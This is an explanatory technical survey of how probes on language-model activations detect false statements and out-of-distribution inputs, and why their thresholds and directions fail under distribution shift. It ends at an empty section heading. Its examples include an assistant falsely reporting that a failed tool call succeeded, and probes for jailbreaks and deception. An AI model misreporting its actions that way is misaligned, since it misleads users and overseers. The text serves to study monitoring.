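# Limits of supervised probing for out-of-distribution detection in language models

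## What probes are, and the two tasks they are asked to do

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to estimate some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers became interested in probes partly because language models sometimes write falsehoods even when a probe could distinguish the true answer from the false one using those numbers. Probes also add little computation, since the model already computes the numbers they use.

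Engineers have begun to use probes outside research. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running them inside the systems that serve live users, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they effectively complement other classifiers in detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. The Gemini study also reports that robustness to distribution shift, a change in the kind of input that arrives, remains difficult for both probes and classifiers built from whole language models. A probe learns from labelled examples, and later inputs may not resemble them.

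### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward component reworks each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector:

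vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's contribution + feedforward's contribution

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It generates text by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the full computation. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which some papers call representations or hidden states.

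*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers. A probe usually reads a small part of this, often a single vector. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so only the activation at the last position can reflect the whole input, and many probes read that one.

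### Training a small classifier on a frozen model

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer in image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. Like a thermometer, a probe should measure the network without changing it, so training updates only the probe's own weights and the network stays frozen.

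A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(θ·x + b), where p is the probe's output, x the activation vector, θ the list of weights, b the constant and σ the sigmoid function. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 values to learn, while the language model has billions.

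Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes of this kind on simple template statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" (true) and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland" (false). They also tested the probes on other material, including claims about companies from Azaria and Mitchell's true-false dataset. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, they recorded the layer 15 activation at the full stop that ends each statement. Logistic regression can find θ from such recordings by adjusting the weights step by step until true statements score high and false ones low. A quicker method is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Either way, θ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along it a new activation lies. Accuracy on more city sentences cannot show whether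 that direction tracks truth or something that merely accompanies truth in sentences about cities.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

A truth probe of this kind is supervised, meaning that every training example is labeled with the right answer, whereas unsupervised methods don't use these labels. Papers in this field use the word "probe" for two quite different projects, and tend not to specify which they mean.

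In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth without labels. They wrote out each yes-or-no question with both answers, then searched for a direction in the activations that classifies one version as true and the other as false. The output is still a judgment about truth, as it is for a supervised probe.

The other task is to model familiar data closely enough to detect departures from it. This kind of novelty detector collects activations from familiar text, records where they lie and how widely they spread, and scores each new input by its distance from them. The score does not measure truth. The detector may still depend on human judgement, because someone has to choose the familiar set. For example, in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava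 and colleagues (2026) fit theirs to conversations already labelled "safe".

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Both tasks depend on a notion of familiarity, which must be defined relative to a reference set. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the data used to build a particular probe or detector, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A recipe, for example, is OOD for a probe trained on statements about cities, but ID for a probe trained on recipes from the same source.

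*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides departures from a reference set into background shift and semantic shift. In a background shift, the style or topic changes but the classifier's question still applies. Between film reviews and book reviews, for example, "movie" changes to "book", but "beautifully" still signals praise. In a semantic shift, the classifier has no category for the new content, as when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers. Real inputs often mix the two, and the paper sorts them by whichever dominates.

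Even among background shifts, the effect on accuracy varies. Arora, Huang and He fine-tuned a language model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it was 93.8% accurate on film reviews and 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews of businesses. They also trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% when the source of the text changed. They class both changes of source as mainly background shift. We therefore can't tell whether a classifier will get an input wrong just from knowing that the input is OOD.

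Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, covers so much text that very little a user types is wholly new to the model. It can still be new to the probe, because the probe's weights come only from its own labelled examples. Feng and colleagues concede that their test conversations are not OOD relative to pretraining. They argue that this matters less than it seems, since a guard model (a language model fine-tuned to label conversations safe or unsafe) learns which behaviour counts as harmful from the later, narrower training. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a probe. Pretraining may give the model rich activations for a software log, but a probe fitted to city sentences has not learned which part of those activations matters.

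### One input, two right answers

Suppose a probe has learned from true and false statements about cities, and the next thing it receives is a conversation with a software assistant. The user asks the assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The assistant calls the to-do program, the program returns an error, and the assistant tells the user that the task is now on the list. (The case is adapted from the benchmark of Feng and colleagues.)

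For transfer, which means staying correct on a new kind of input, the right answer is "false", because the assistant's report is false. For OOD detection, the right answer is "new", and it would still be "new" if the call had gone through and the report were accurate.

| Input | Right answer for transfer | Right answer for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." | true | familiar |
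| "The city of Hanoi is in Poland." | false | familiar |
| The call succeeds and the assistant reports success | true | new |
| The call fails and the assistant reports success | false | new |

The two answers occur in every combination, so neither can substitute for the other. A probe that transferred perfectly would catch the false report but would not show that the input was unusual. A perfect OOD detector would flag both software conversations, and a person would still have to find out which one contained the falsehood.

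The tasks also differ in which inputs they apply to. Transfer requires that the probe's original question still make sense for the new input. Marks and Tegmark restrict "truth" to factual statements, and they set aside even a question followed by its answer, such as "What country is Paris in? France". A request for a poem is even further from a factual statement. A truth probe will output a number for it, as it does for any vector, but no number would be correct. OOD detection does have a correct answer for the poem, but an input can be OOD without being harmful. For example, a detector with an English reference set correctly flags a harmless conversation in Swahili as OOD, but the flag is a false alarm for anyone looking for misconduct.

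### Scoring a probe

Probes and detectors produce scores, and the most common measure of how well the scores separate two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random member of the group to be detected scores higher than a random member of the other group. For example, suppose higher scores mean "more likely false", and three false statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 while four true ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The false statement scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible false-true pairs, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed, with true statements tending to score higher than false ones.

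An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two groups it compares. A value of 0.92 could describe how well a truth probe separates true statements from false ones, or how well a method separates new inputs from familiar ones, which is OOD detection. A method can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other.

Anyone running a monitor also has to choose the score above which it raises an alarm. This threshold has to be strict because harmless inputs usually far outnumber harmful ones. With a million harmless conversations a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of bad conversations the monitor catches when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. For example, if the threshold is set so that exactly ten of 1,000 familiar harmless conversations score above it, and 90 of 200 bad conversations also do,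 recall is 45%.

The two measures can give very different results. If every bad conversation scores above 950 of the 1,000 harmless ones but below the other 50, the AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But the monitor catches nothing, because its threshold is among the top ten harmless scores.

### Why an old threshold can fail on new data

That failure can happen on data from a single source. A change of source can cause another, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold depends on their actual values. Suppose harmless inputs from the old source score between 1 and 4, bad ones score between 6 and 9, and the threshold is 5. If a new source raises every score by 5, harmless inputs score 6 to 9 and bad ones 11 to 14. The AUROC is still 1.0 because the order hasn't changed, but the monitor flags every harmless input. If the scores had dropped by 5 instead, it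 would have flagged nothing. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) evaluate probes for deception and other behaviours in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They prefer AUROC to accuracy because, in their view, no threshold is comparable between ID and OOD data. That is a sound reason for a researcher comparing probes, but it does not help an operator, who needs a threshold before the new data arrive.

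The effect occurs in real monitors. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four chat models to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model do what it would otherwise refuse. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the same thresholds flagged between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the source of the prompts. Each threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but they estimate that chance would explain a rate of only up to about 9%. The probes nonetheless had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 across twelve families of jailbreak. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts would have brought the rates closer to 5%, but that requires already having such prompts.

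The same difficulty affects the probe's training even more deeply. Training a classifier to label inputs "familiar" or "new" requires examples of both, and Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, name the lack of representative OOD data as a major challenge for the field. A classifier trained on familiar categories also can't be relied on to react to unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently assign an aeroplane to one of the two, because it never had to learn what sets aeroplanes apart. The city probe is in much the same position when the failed software call arrives. An unknown future distribution supplies no examples, labelled or otherwise, so it is unclear how far a classifier built from today's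 labels can be trusted on it.

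## Training a classifier on hidden activations to detect false statements

In an early test of how well such a classifier generalizes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for true and false statements, then tested it on a topic absent from its training data. Their method, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), is still a common baseline, although the language models they used are old and small by 2026 standards. *LUMOS* (2026) includes a version of SAPLMA, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) includes another that replaces the neural network with logistic regression.

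One argument for expecting such a classifier to work is based on next-word prediction. After the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to other planets. A model that predicts text well should therefore compute something related to truth by the end of the sentence, though this may not be truth itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspect that truth probes capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

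### The statements

Azaria and Mitchell needed statements that were clearly true or false, on subjects that probably appeared in the model's training data. They found no suitable collection, so they wrote 6,084 statements on six topics: 1,458 on cities, 1,200 on companies, 1,008 on animals, 930 on chemical elements, 876 on inventions and 612 on general scientific facts.

For every topic except scientific facts, they generated statements from a table. The row for hydrogen, for example, lists its symbol, atomic number, standard state and other properties. They used one value from the row to make a true statement, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". To make a false one, they replaced that value with one from the same column of a different, randomly chosen row, giving "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". If the two values were the same, they drew again.

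Because rows are swapped, the number 34 also appears in a true statement about selenium, so a classifier can't do well just by learning which words tend to appear in false statements. But swapping also makes nearly all the false statements false in the same way, by pairing a name with a property that belongs to something else. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, and a classifier that only detected unfamiliar pairings could do well on them.

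Azaria and Mitchell got their scientific facts by asking ChatGPT for well-known ones and then for the opposite of each. For example, the opposite of "The sky is often cloudy when it's going to rain" replaced "cloudy" with "clear". Two people checked the results, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped the 48 facts that either checker questioned.

### The network and its results

The researchers ran each statement through OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b, two Meta models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, and recorded the activation at the final word. They did not know which layer would work best, since the last layer mostly serves to pick the next token and early layers probably deal with low-level features of the text. So they trained a separate classifier on each of five layers: 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last.

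The classifier passes the activation x through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and then through a sigmoid:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

h₃ = ReLU(W₃h₂ + b₃)

p = σ(w·h₃ + c)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This lets the network respond to interactions between inputs, which a linear probe can't do. The network has about 1.09 million parameters, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same activation. Training makes five passes over the data.

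Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics each time and tested it on the sixth. When the test topic was cities, for example, the network trained on the 4,626 statements about the other five topics. They repeated every run three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracies, shown here for each model's best layer.

| Test topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 | BERT embeddings | Prompting with 5 examples |
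|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% | 54% | 54% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% | 55% | 48% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% | 56% | 57% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% | 55% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% | 53% | 51% |
| Average | 71% | 83% | 54% | 54% |

The BERT column is the more informative baseline. Azaria and Mitchell trained an identical network on vectors for the same sentences from BERT, an older and smaller language model. That network's accuracy was 54%, barely better than guessing, since half the statements are true. This suggests that the wording alone does not reveal which statements are true.

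The prompting baseline showed OPT-6.7b five labelled statements on the test topic and compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" for a new one. This comparison favoured the probe, which had thousands of labelled examples. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied why probes outperform direct questions. The probes did better for both models tested on all three sets of questions, by margins from under 1 point to over 20, and much of the advantage came from better-calibrated confidence on uncertain answers. But after one of the models, GPT-2 XL, was fine-tuned on labelled answers, direct questions outperformed the probe on two of the three sets. Some of SAPLMA's lead over prompting is therefore probably due to its labels.

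The averages also slightly overstate SAPLMA's accuracy, because Azaria and Mitchell identified the best of the five layers from the test scores. The other layers averaged 64% to 69% for OPT-6.7b and 71% to 81% for Llama-2-7b.

Accuracy varies widely by topic, with a 20-point difference between cities and animals for OPT-6.7b. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models had read more about cities and companies than about chemical elements and the less common animals. Alternatively, what the network learned from the other five topics may carry over better to some topics than to others. Results from a network trained and tested on the same topic would help to separate the two explanations, but they report none. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It rebuilt the network on the newer Llama 3.1 8B, mixed all six topics into both training and test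 data, and reported an AUROC of at least 0.96. It changed the model as well as the split, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from seeing every topic in training.

### Checking for memorisation

A network with a million parameters might memorise its training statements. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this by randomly shuffling the true and false labels and retraining. The layer 20 network for OPT-6.7b reached 86.4% accuracy on its training data with the real labels, but only 62.5% with shuffled labels. They conclude that the network can't completely overfit and must be using real structure in the activations.

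The conclusion about structure seems right, but the check can't show what the structure represents. A network that detected unfamiliar pairings of names and properties would also fit the real labels much better than shuffled ones. Bao and colleagues kept the labels and randomized the language model's weights instead. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 AUROC when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and all four scored 1.0 when it had its pretrained weights. So the structure comes from pretraining and not from the probe, but this check doesn't show what it represents either.

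The drop from 86.4% on training statements to 71% on a new topic is due partly to ordinary overfitting and partly to the change of topic, in unknown proportions.

### What "out-of-distribution" meant here

Azaria and Mitchell write that their classifier is trained on "out-of-distribution data", meaning that the test topic is missing from the training set. This is a legitimate use of the term, since a statement about hydrogen comes from a different source than statements about cities and companies. Holding out a topic is also a stricter test than the usual random split, in which every topic appears in both the training and test sets.

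Holding out one topic for testing creates only a mild distribution shift. Five of the six topics consist of short sentences that fill similar templates with a name and one of its properties, and their false statements are all made by swapping in a property from another row of the data. When one of these topics is held out, the classifier is tested on new nouns in the same kind of sentence. Azaria and Mitchell argue that the held-out topic forces SAPLMA to extract the model's "internal belief", but the design doesn't support so strong a claim, because anything that accompanies truth in all six topics will carry over to the held-out one just as well as truth does.

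The scientific facts are a partial exception, because ChatGPT wrote them without a template. Accuracy on them was 68% and 83%, close to each model's average. This is the best evidence in this experiment that the network learned something broader than how to detect a swapped row.

### Sentences the model wrote itself

The natural use for such a classifier is to check what a language model writes, so Azaria and Mitchell also tested it on text from OPT-6.7b. They gave the model a true statement from outside the dataset and had it write the next sentence, always choosing the most probable word. After they discarded sentences that made no factual claim, 245 remained. Three people checked these against the web and labeled them by majority vote, and 48.6% were labeled true. Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifiers on all 6,084 original statements and averaged the accuracies over 14 training runs.

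| Layer | Accuracy on held-out topics | Accuracy on OPT's sentences, threshold 0.5 | AUROC on OPT's sentences | Refitted threshold | Accuracy with refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 56% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 20 | 71% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.91 | 66% |
| 24 | 69% | 61% | 0.74 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 28 | 65% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.88 | 71% |
| Last | 64% | 62% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 71% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the networks' accuracy was between 56% and 64%. They still ranked true sentences above false ones fairly often, with an AUROC of up to 0.76. But their scores had shifted upwards overall, and they labeled about 70% of the sentences "true" when fewer than half were.

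Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the network labels any plausible sentence true. That would be a serious weakness, because a language model generates the words it assigns the highest probability, so its mistakes are usually plausible. It would seldom write that the atomic number of hydrogen is 34. Their other explanation is that the new sentences are less clear-cut. For example, the judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, though Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter. This explanation is probably partly right, but GPT-4's labels matched the judges' on 84.4% of the sentences, so most of the labels were probably reasonable.

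To correct the threshold, they then set aside 30% of the sentences, about 74, and used the labels to find the threshold that worked best, which was about 0.88 for layer 28. Accuracy on the remaining sentences rose from 64% to 71%.

Nobody could make this repair for an unknown distribution, because it requires sentences from the new source that people have checked, and there are none before the new inputs arrive. Nothing in the original 6,084 statements would have suggested a threshold of 0.88, or even that the threshold should go up. The score doesn't help either, because passing a number through a sigmoid does not make it a calibrated probability, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. A score of 0.5 might mean that the language model has no firm information about the statement, or that the probe can't tell true from false in that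 region of activation space.

One could set the threshold without labels by choosing the value at which half of the new sentences are classified as true, as Marks and Tegmark did for a prompting baseline. This rule would have worked reasonably well on OPT's sentences, but only because about half of them were true. If 95% of a new batch were true, the rule would misclassify at least 45% of the batch as false.

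The choice of layer also depended on the labels. Layer 20 was the best of the five on held-out topics and layer 28 was fourth, but layer 28 was the best on sentences OPT generated. Azaria and Mitchell say they have no good guess as to why. Choosing layer 20 based on the topic tests would have given 60% accuracy on OPT's sentences, or 66% even with a refitted threshold.

Later work also found that a probe's ranking can transfer to new domains even when its threshold does not. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained a probe for compliance, rather than truth, in each of 20 domains and tested each probe on the other 19. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 in the training domain to 0.943 in the others. But thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate in the training domain produced a rate of 26% or more in the worst 5% of domain pairs.

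### Three linear probes

Most researchers have since replaced SAPLMA's network with a linear probe, apparently with little loss in performance. Bao and colleagues compared the network with three linear methods and found negligible differences from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Haller and colleagues' linear version also reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the six mixed topics. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, likewise produces a linear direction.

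Linear methods differ in how they find the direction θ and the constant b.

Logistic regression searches for the θ and b that make the labels most probable. Writing y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one, with p = σ(θ·x + b) as before, it minimises

L = −Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The sum runs over all training statements. At each step of the search, a statement changes θ in proportion to y − p, so a confident mistake has a large effect and a confident correct answer has almost none. When there are fewer statements than the 4,096 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates the training data perfectly. Marks and Tegmark note that the search then drifts towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, and that only the few statements closest to the gap determine this direction. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which limits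 the drift.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses a variant of logistic regression that subtracts the average training activation μ from x and drops the constant, so that p = σ(θ·(x − μ)). The boundary between true and false therefore passes through μ. If a new source shifts all the activations along θ, the boundary does not move with them.

The difference of class means requires no search at all:

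θ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation of the true statements and μ₀ that of the false ones. The constant has to come from somewhere else. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places the boundary halfway between the two averages, which makes b = −θ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2, while *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) keeps θ and fits b by logistic regression.

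Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects this direction for the spread of the data:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, not a sum. It measures how much activations vary around their class average in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of noisy directions. If the spread is the same in all directions, LDA and the difference of means give the same direction. Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the LDA direction, given unlimited data and two bell-shaped classes with the same covariance.

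To see what the correction does, suppose an activation has only two numbers, and each averages 1 higher for true statements than for false ones. Within each class, the first number has variance 1, the second has variance 9, and they vary independently. The difference of means gives both numbers a weight of 1. LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1/9, so it largely ignores the noisier number. If both classes are normally distributed, LDA has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means. Now suppose the variances are swapped in data from a new source. The difference of means still scores 0.67, but LDA, with its old weights, falls to 0.60.

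Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when the test and training data come from the same distribution, and otherwise use the plain difference of means. The example shows why this is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the plain version is always safer. A new source may also have the same spread but different averages.

LDA has a practical difficulty too. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer statements than dimensions it has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a multiple of the identity matrix I before inverting:

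θ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A very large λ produces the difference of means, and smaller values correct more strongly for the spread. Choosing λ by accuracy on familiar data sets how much the classifier relies on the spread of that data.

The choice of probing method can matter even when every method fits the training data well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained three kinds of probe on how models handle competing instructions. All three separated the classes cleanly, but their directions had little in common. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, the average similarity was 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression, 0.07 between logistic regression and the difference of means, and 0.02 between the difference of means and LDA. Probes that agree on the training data can therefore classify new data differently, and good scores on the training distribution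 are not enough to determine which probe to trust.

### Choosing the layer

Azaria and Mitchell tried several layers and kept the best, and many later papers do the same with a separate validation set. Bao and colleagues instead compute a ratio for each layer: the variance between the averages for true and false statements, divided by the variance within each class. They use the layer with the highest ratio, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B.

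Marks and Tegmark looked for activations that affect whether the model labels a statement true or false. They gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:", and replaced one activation with the corresponding one from a true statement about Toronto. They repeated this for every layer and token to see which replacements moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of activations that had this effect was at the end of the statement. For LLaMA-2-13B, they used the activation from layer 15, the last layer in that group.

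A probe can also read less or more than one layer's activation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data, while many were no better than chance. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) selected several locations by validation accuracy and combined them.

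The exact layer a probe reads sometimes hardly matters. Sadeghi and Becker fixed theirs in advance at 44% of the model's depth, and a later sweep over ten depths showed that, on familiar kinds of data, its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in each of three models. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer differs between tasks, with simple facts becoming separable at earlier layers than arithmetic. In their results, a probe can be almost perfect from layer 4 onwards on the kind of statement it was trained on, yet reverse its answers on negated statements until the middle layers. Validation data from the training distribution would not have revealed this difference between layers.

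### Choosing the token

Most truth probes use the activation at the last token, but small differences in position matter. When Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the last word instead of the full stop after it, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so true and false statements ending in "China" appeared together.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad doubt that the last token is the right place to probe, since the model would have to carry information about truth forward from the point where the claim was completed. There is good evidence for their view in longer answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer questions freely and trained probes at different positions to predict whether the answer was correct. Probes worked best at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence that names Connecticut's capital and then describes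 the city. For Mistral-7b-instruct, AUROC rose from 0.71 at the last generated token to 0.85 at the answer on trivia questions, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics. For Llama 3 8b-instruct on trivia, the gain was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83.

Finding the answer takes extra work, and Orgad and colleagues used another language model to do it. That is feasible when every input is a question with a short answer. Azaria and Mitchell observe that in a longer text, the activations may reflect several statements at once, some correct and some not. They suggest subtracting the activation recorded after the previous statement and training the classifier on the difference, but they did not test this. In the conversation about the to-do list, someone would have to choose whether to apply the probe to the program's error message, the assistant's report or the last token, and a training set of single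 sentences gives no basis for that choice.

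## How truth probes fare on new topics, wordings and tasks

Nearly all of Azaria and Mitchell's statements are affirmative, like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". A probe trained on them might detect truth, or only whether a name and a property match. Negated statements distinguish these two possibilities. "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but Paris and Japan don't match, so a probe that detects matches should classify it as false.

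Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B tended to assign lower probability to true negated statements than to false ones. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations. A probe that had only learned to detect probable text should therefore do worse than guessing on these statements.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA classifier on negated statements. They rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, using the six original topics and 10,000 further statements about capital cities. They then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

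The training data in the first round included only the original datasets, without the test topic. The second round restored the test topic's original statements and added negated statements from the other topic.

| Test set | Negations added to training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | none | 37% | 37% | 41% |
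| Negated facts | negated companies | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | none | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | none | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies | negated facts | 60% | 63% | 57% |

In the first round, five of the six scores on negated statements were worse than guessing. In the second round, the training data included the affirmative version of every test statement, but accuracy still didn't exceed 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in contexts that are even slightly broader.

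The second round is weaker evidence than the first. For the test on facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 others, so negations made up only about 3% of the training data. A probe could fit the rest very well without learning what "not" does. They accept that more negations would probably produce better probes.

Their deeper objection is that training examples are harder to vary for truth than for images. An image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand may label a cow on sand as a camel, but more varied photographs can fix this. Researchers can reliably label a statement only if its truth is settled, so the true statements in their training sets will also tend to be verifiable, widely accepted and likely to appear in textbooks. A probe that detects one of these properties will do well on any test set that researchers build in the same way,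 but it may fail on statements whose truth nobody knows, which are the ones for which a probe would be most useful.

### Why a reversed score is worse than a random one

Activations can still contain information about truth when a probe's accuracy is 37%, since swapping the probe's answers would raise it to 63%. A perfectly reversed score, with an AUROC of 0, contains as much information as a perfect one. But using that information requires knowing that the score is reversed, which cannot be determined from the probe's output alone.

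A reversed score does more harm than a random one until somebody notices the reversal. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and a person has time to check the 100 it rates most likely to be false. If the scores are random, about ten of those will be false. If the scores are perfectly reversed, none will be, and all 100 false statements will go unchecked. A system that uses the probe to choose between a right and a wrong answer will be right about half the time with random scores and never with perfectly reversed ones.

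An average can also hide reversal. If a probe ranks affirmative statements perfectly and negated ones in exactly the wrong order, its AUROC on an equal mixture can be 0.5, the same as that of a probe that has learned nothing. A few labels would expose the problem, since a probe guessing at random would misclassify ten out of ten negated statements only about 1 time in 1,000. For an unknown distribution, the operator has no such labels and may not know which inputs to group together.

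### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negation with two directions in activation space. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones. They approximate the activation x for each statement as

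x ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

From this formula we can work out what a difference-of-means probe will do. For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns that direction. For negated statements the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements, minus its average for false ones, is therefore proportional to

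(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe still ranks negated statements mostly correctly if t_G is longer than t_P. It does no better than guessing on them if the two have the same length, and it ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues tested this remedy on LLaMA3-8B with six topics, training on five and testing on the sixth, with negated statements in both sets. Ordinary logistic regression reached 94.5% accuracy. Their own method, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), fits a small classifier to two numbers, the activation's position along t_G and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It reached 93.9%. So adding negations to the training data was enough for new topics, and TTPD brought no further gain.

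TTPD did better than logistic regression under larger changes. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. In another test, the model played roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. TTPD classified 95% of the replies correctly and logistic regression 79%, but the test used only 104 replies, which the first author had judged to be clear lies or clearly truthful.

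The same two directions appeared in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, which is why the paper's title includes the word "universal". But when Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Evidently, some features correlate with truth only in that topic, and a probe trained on one topic can rely on such features.

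### Layers and larger models

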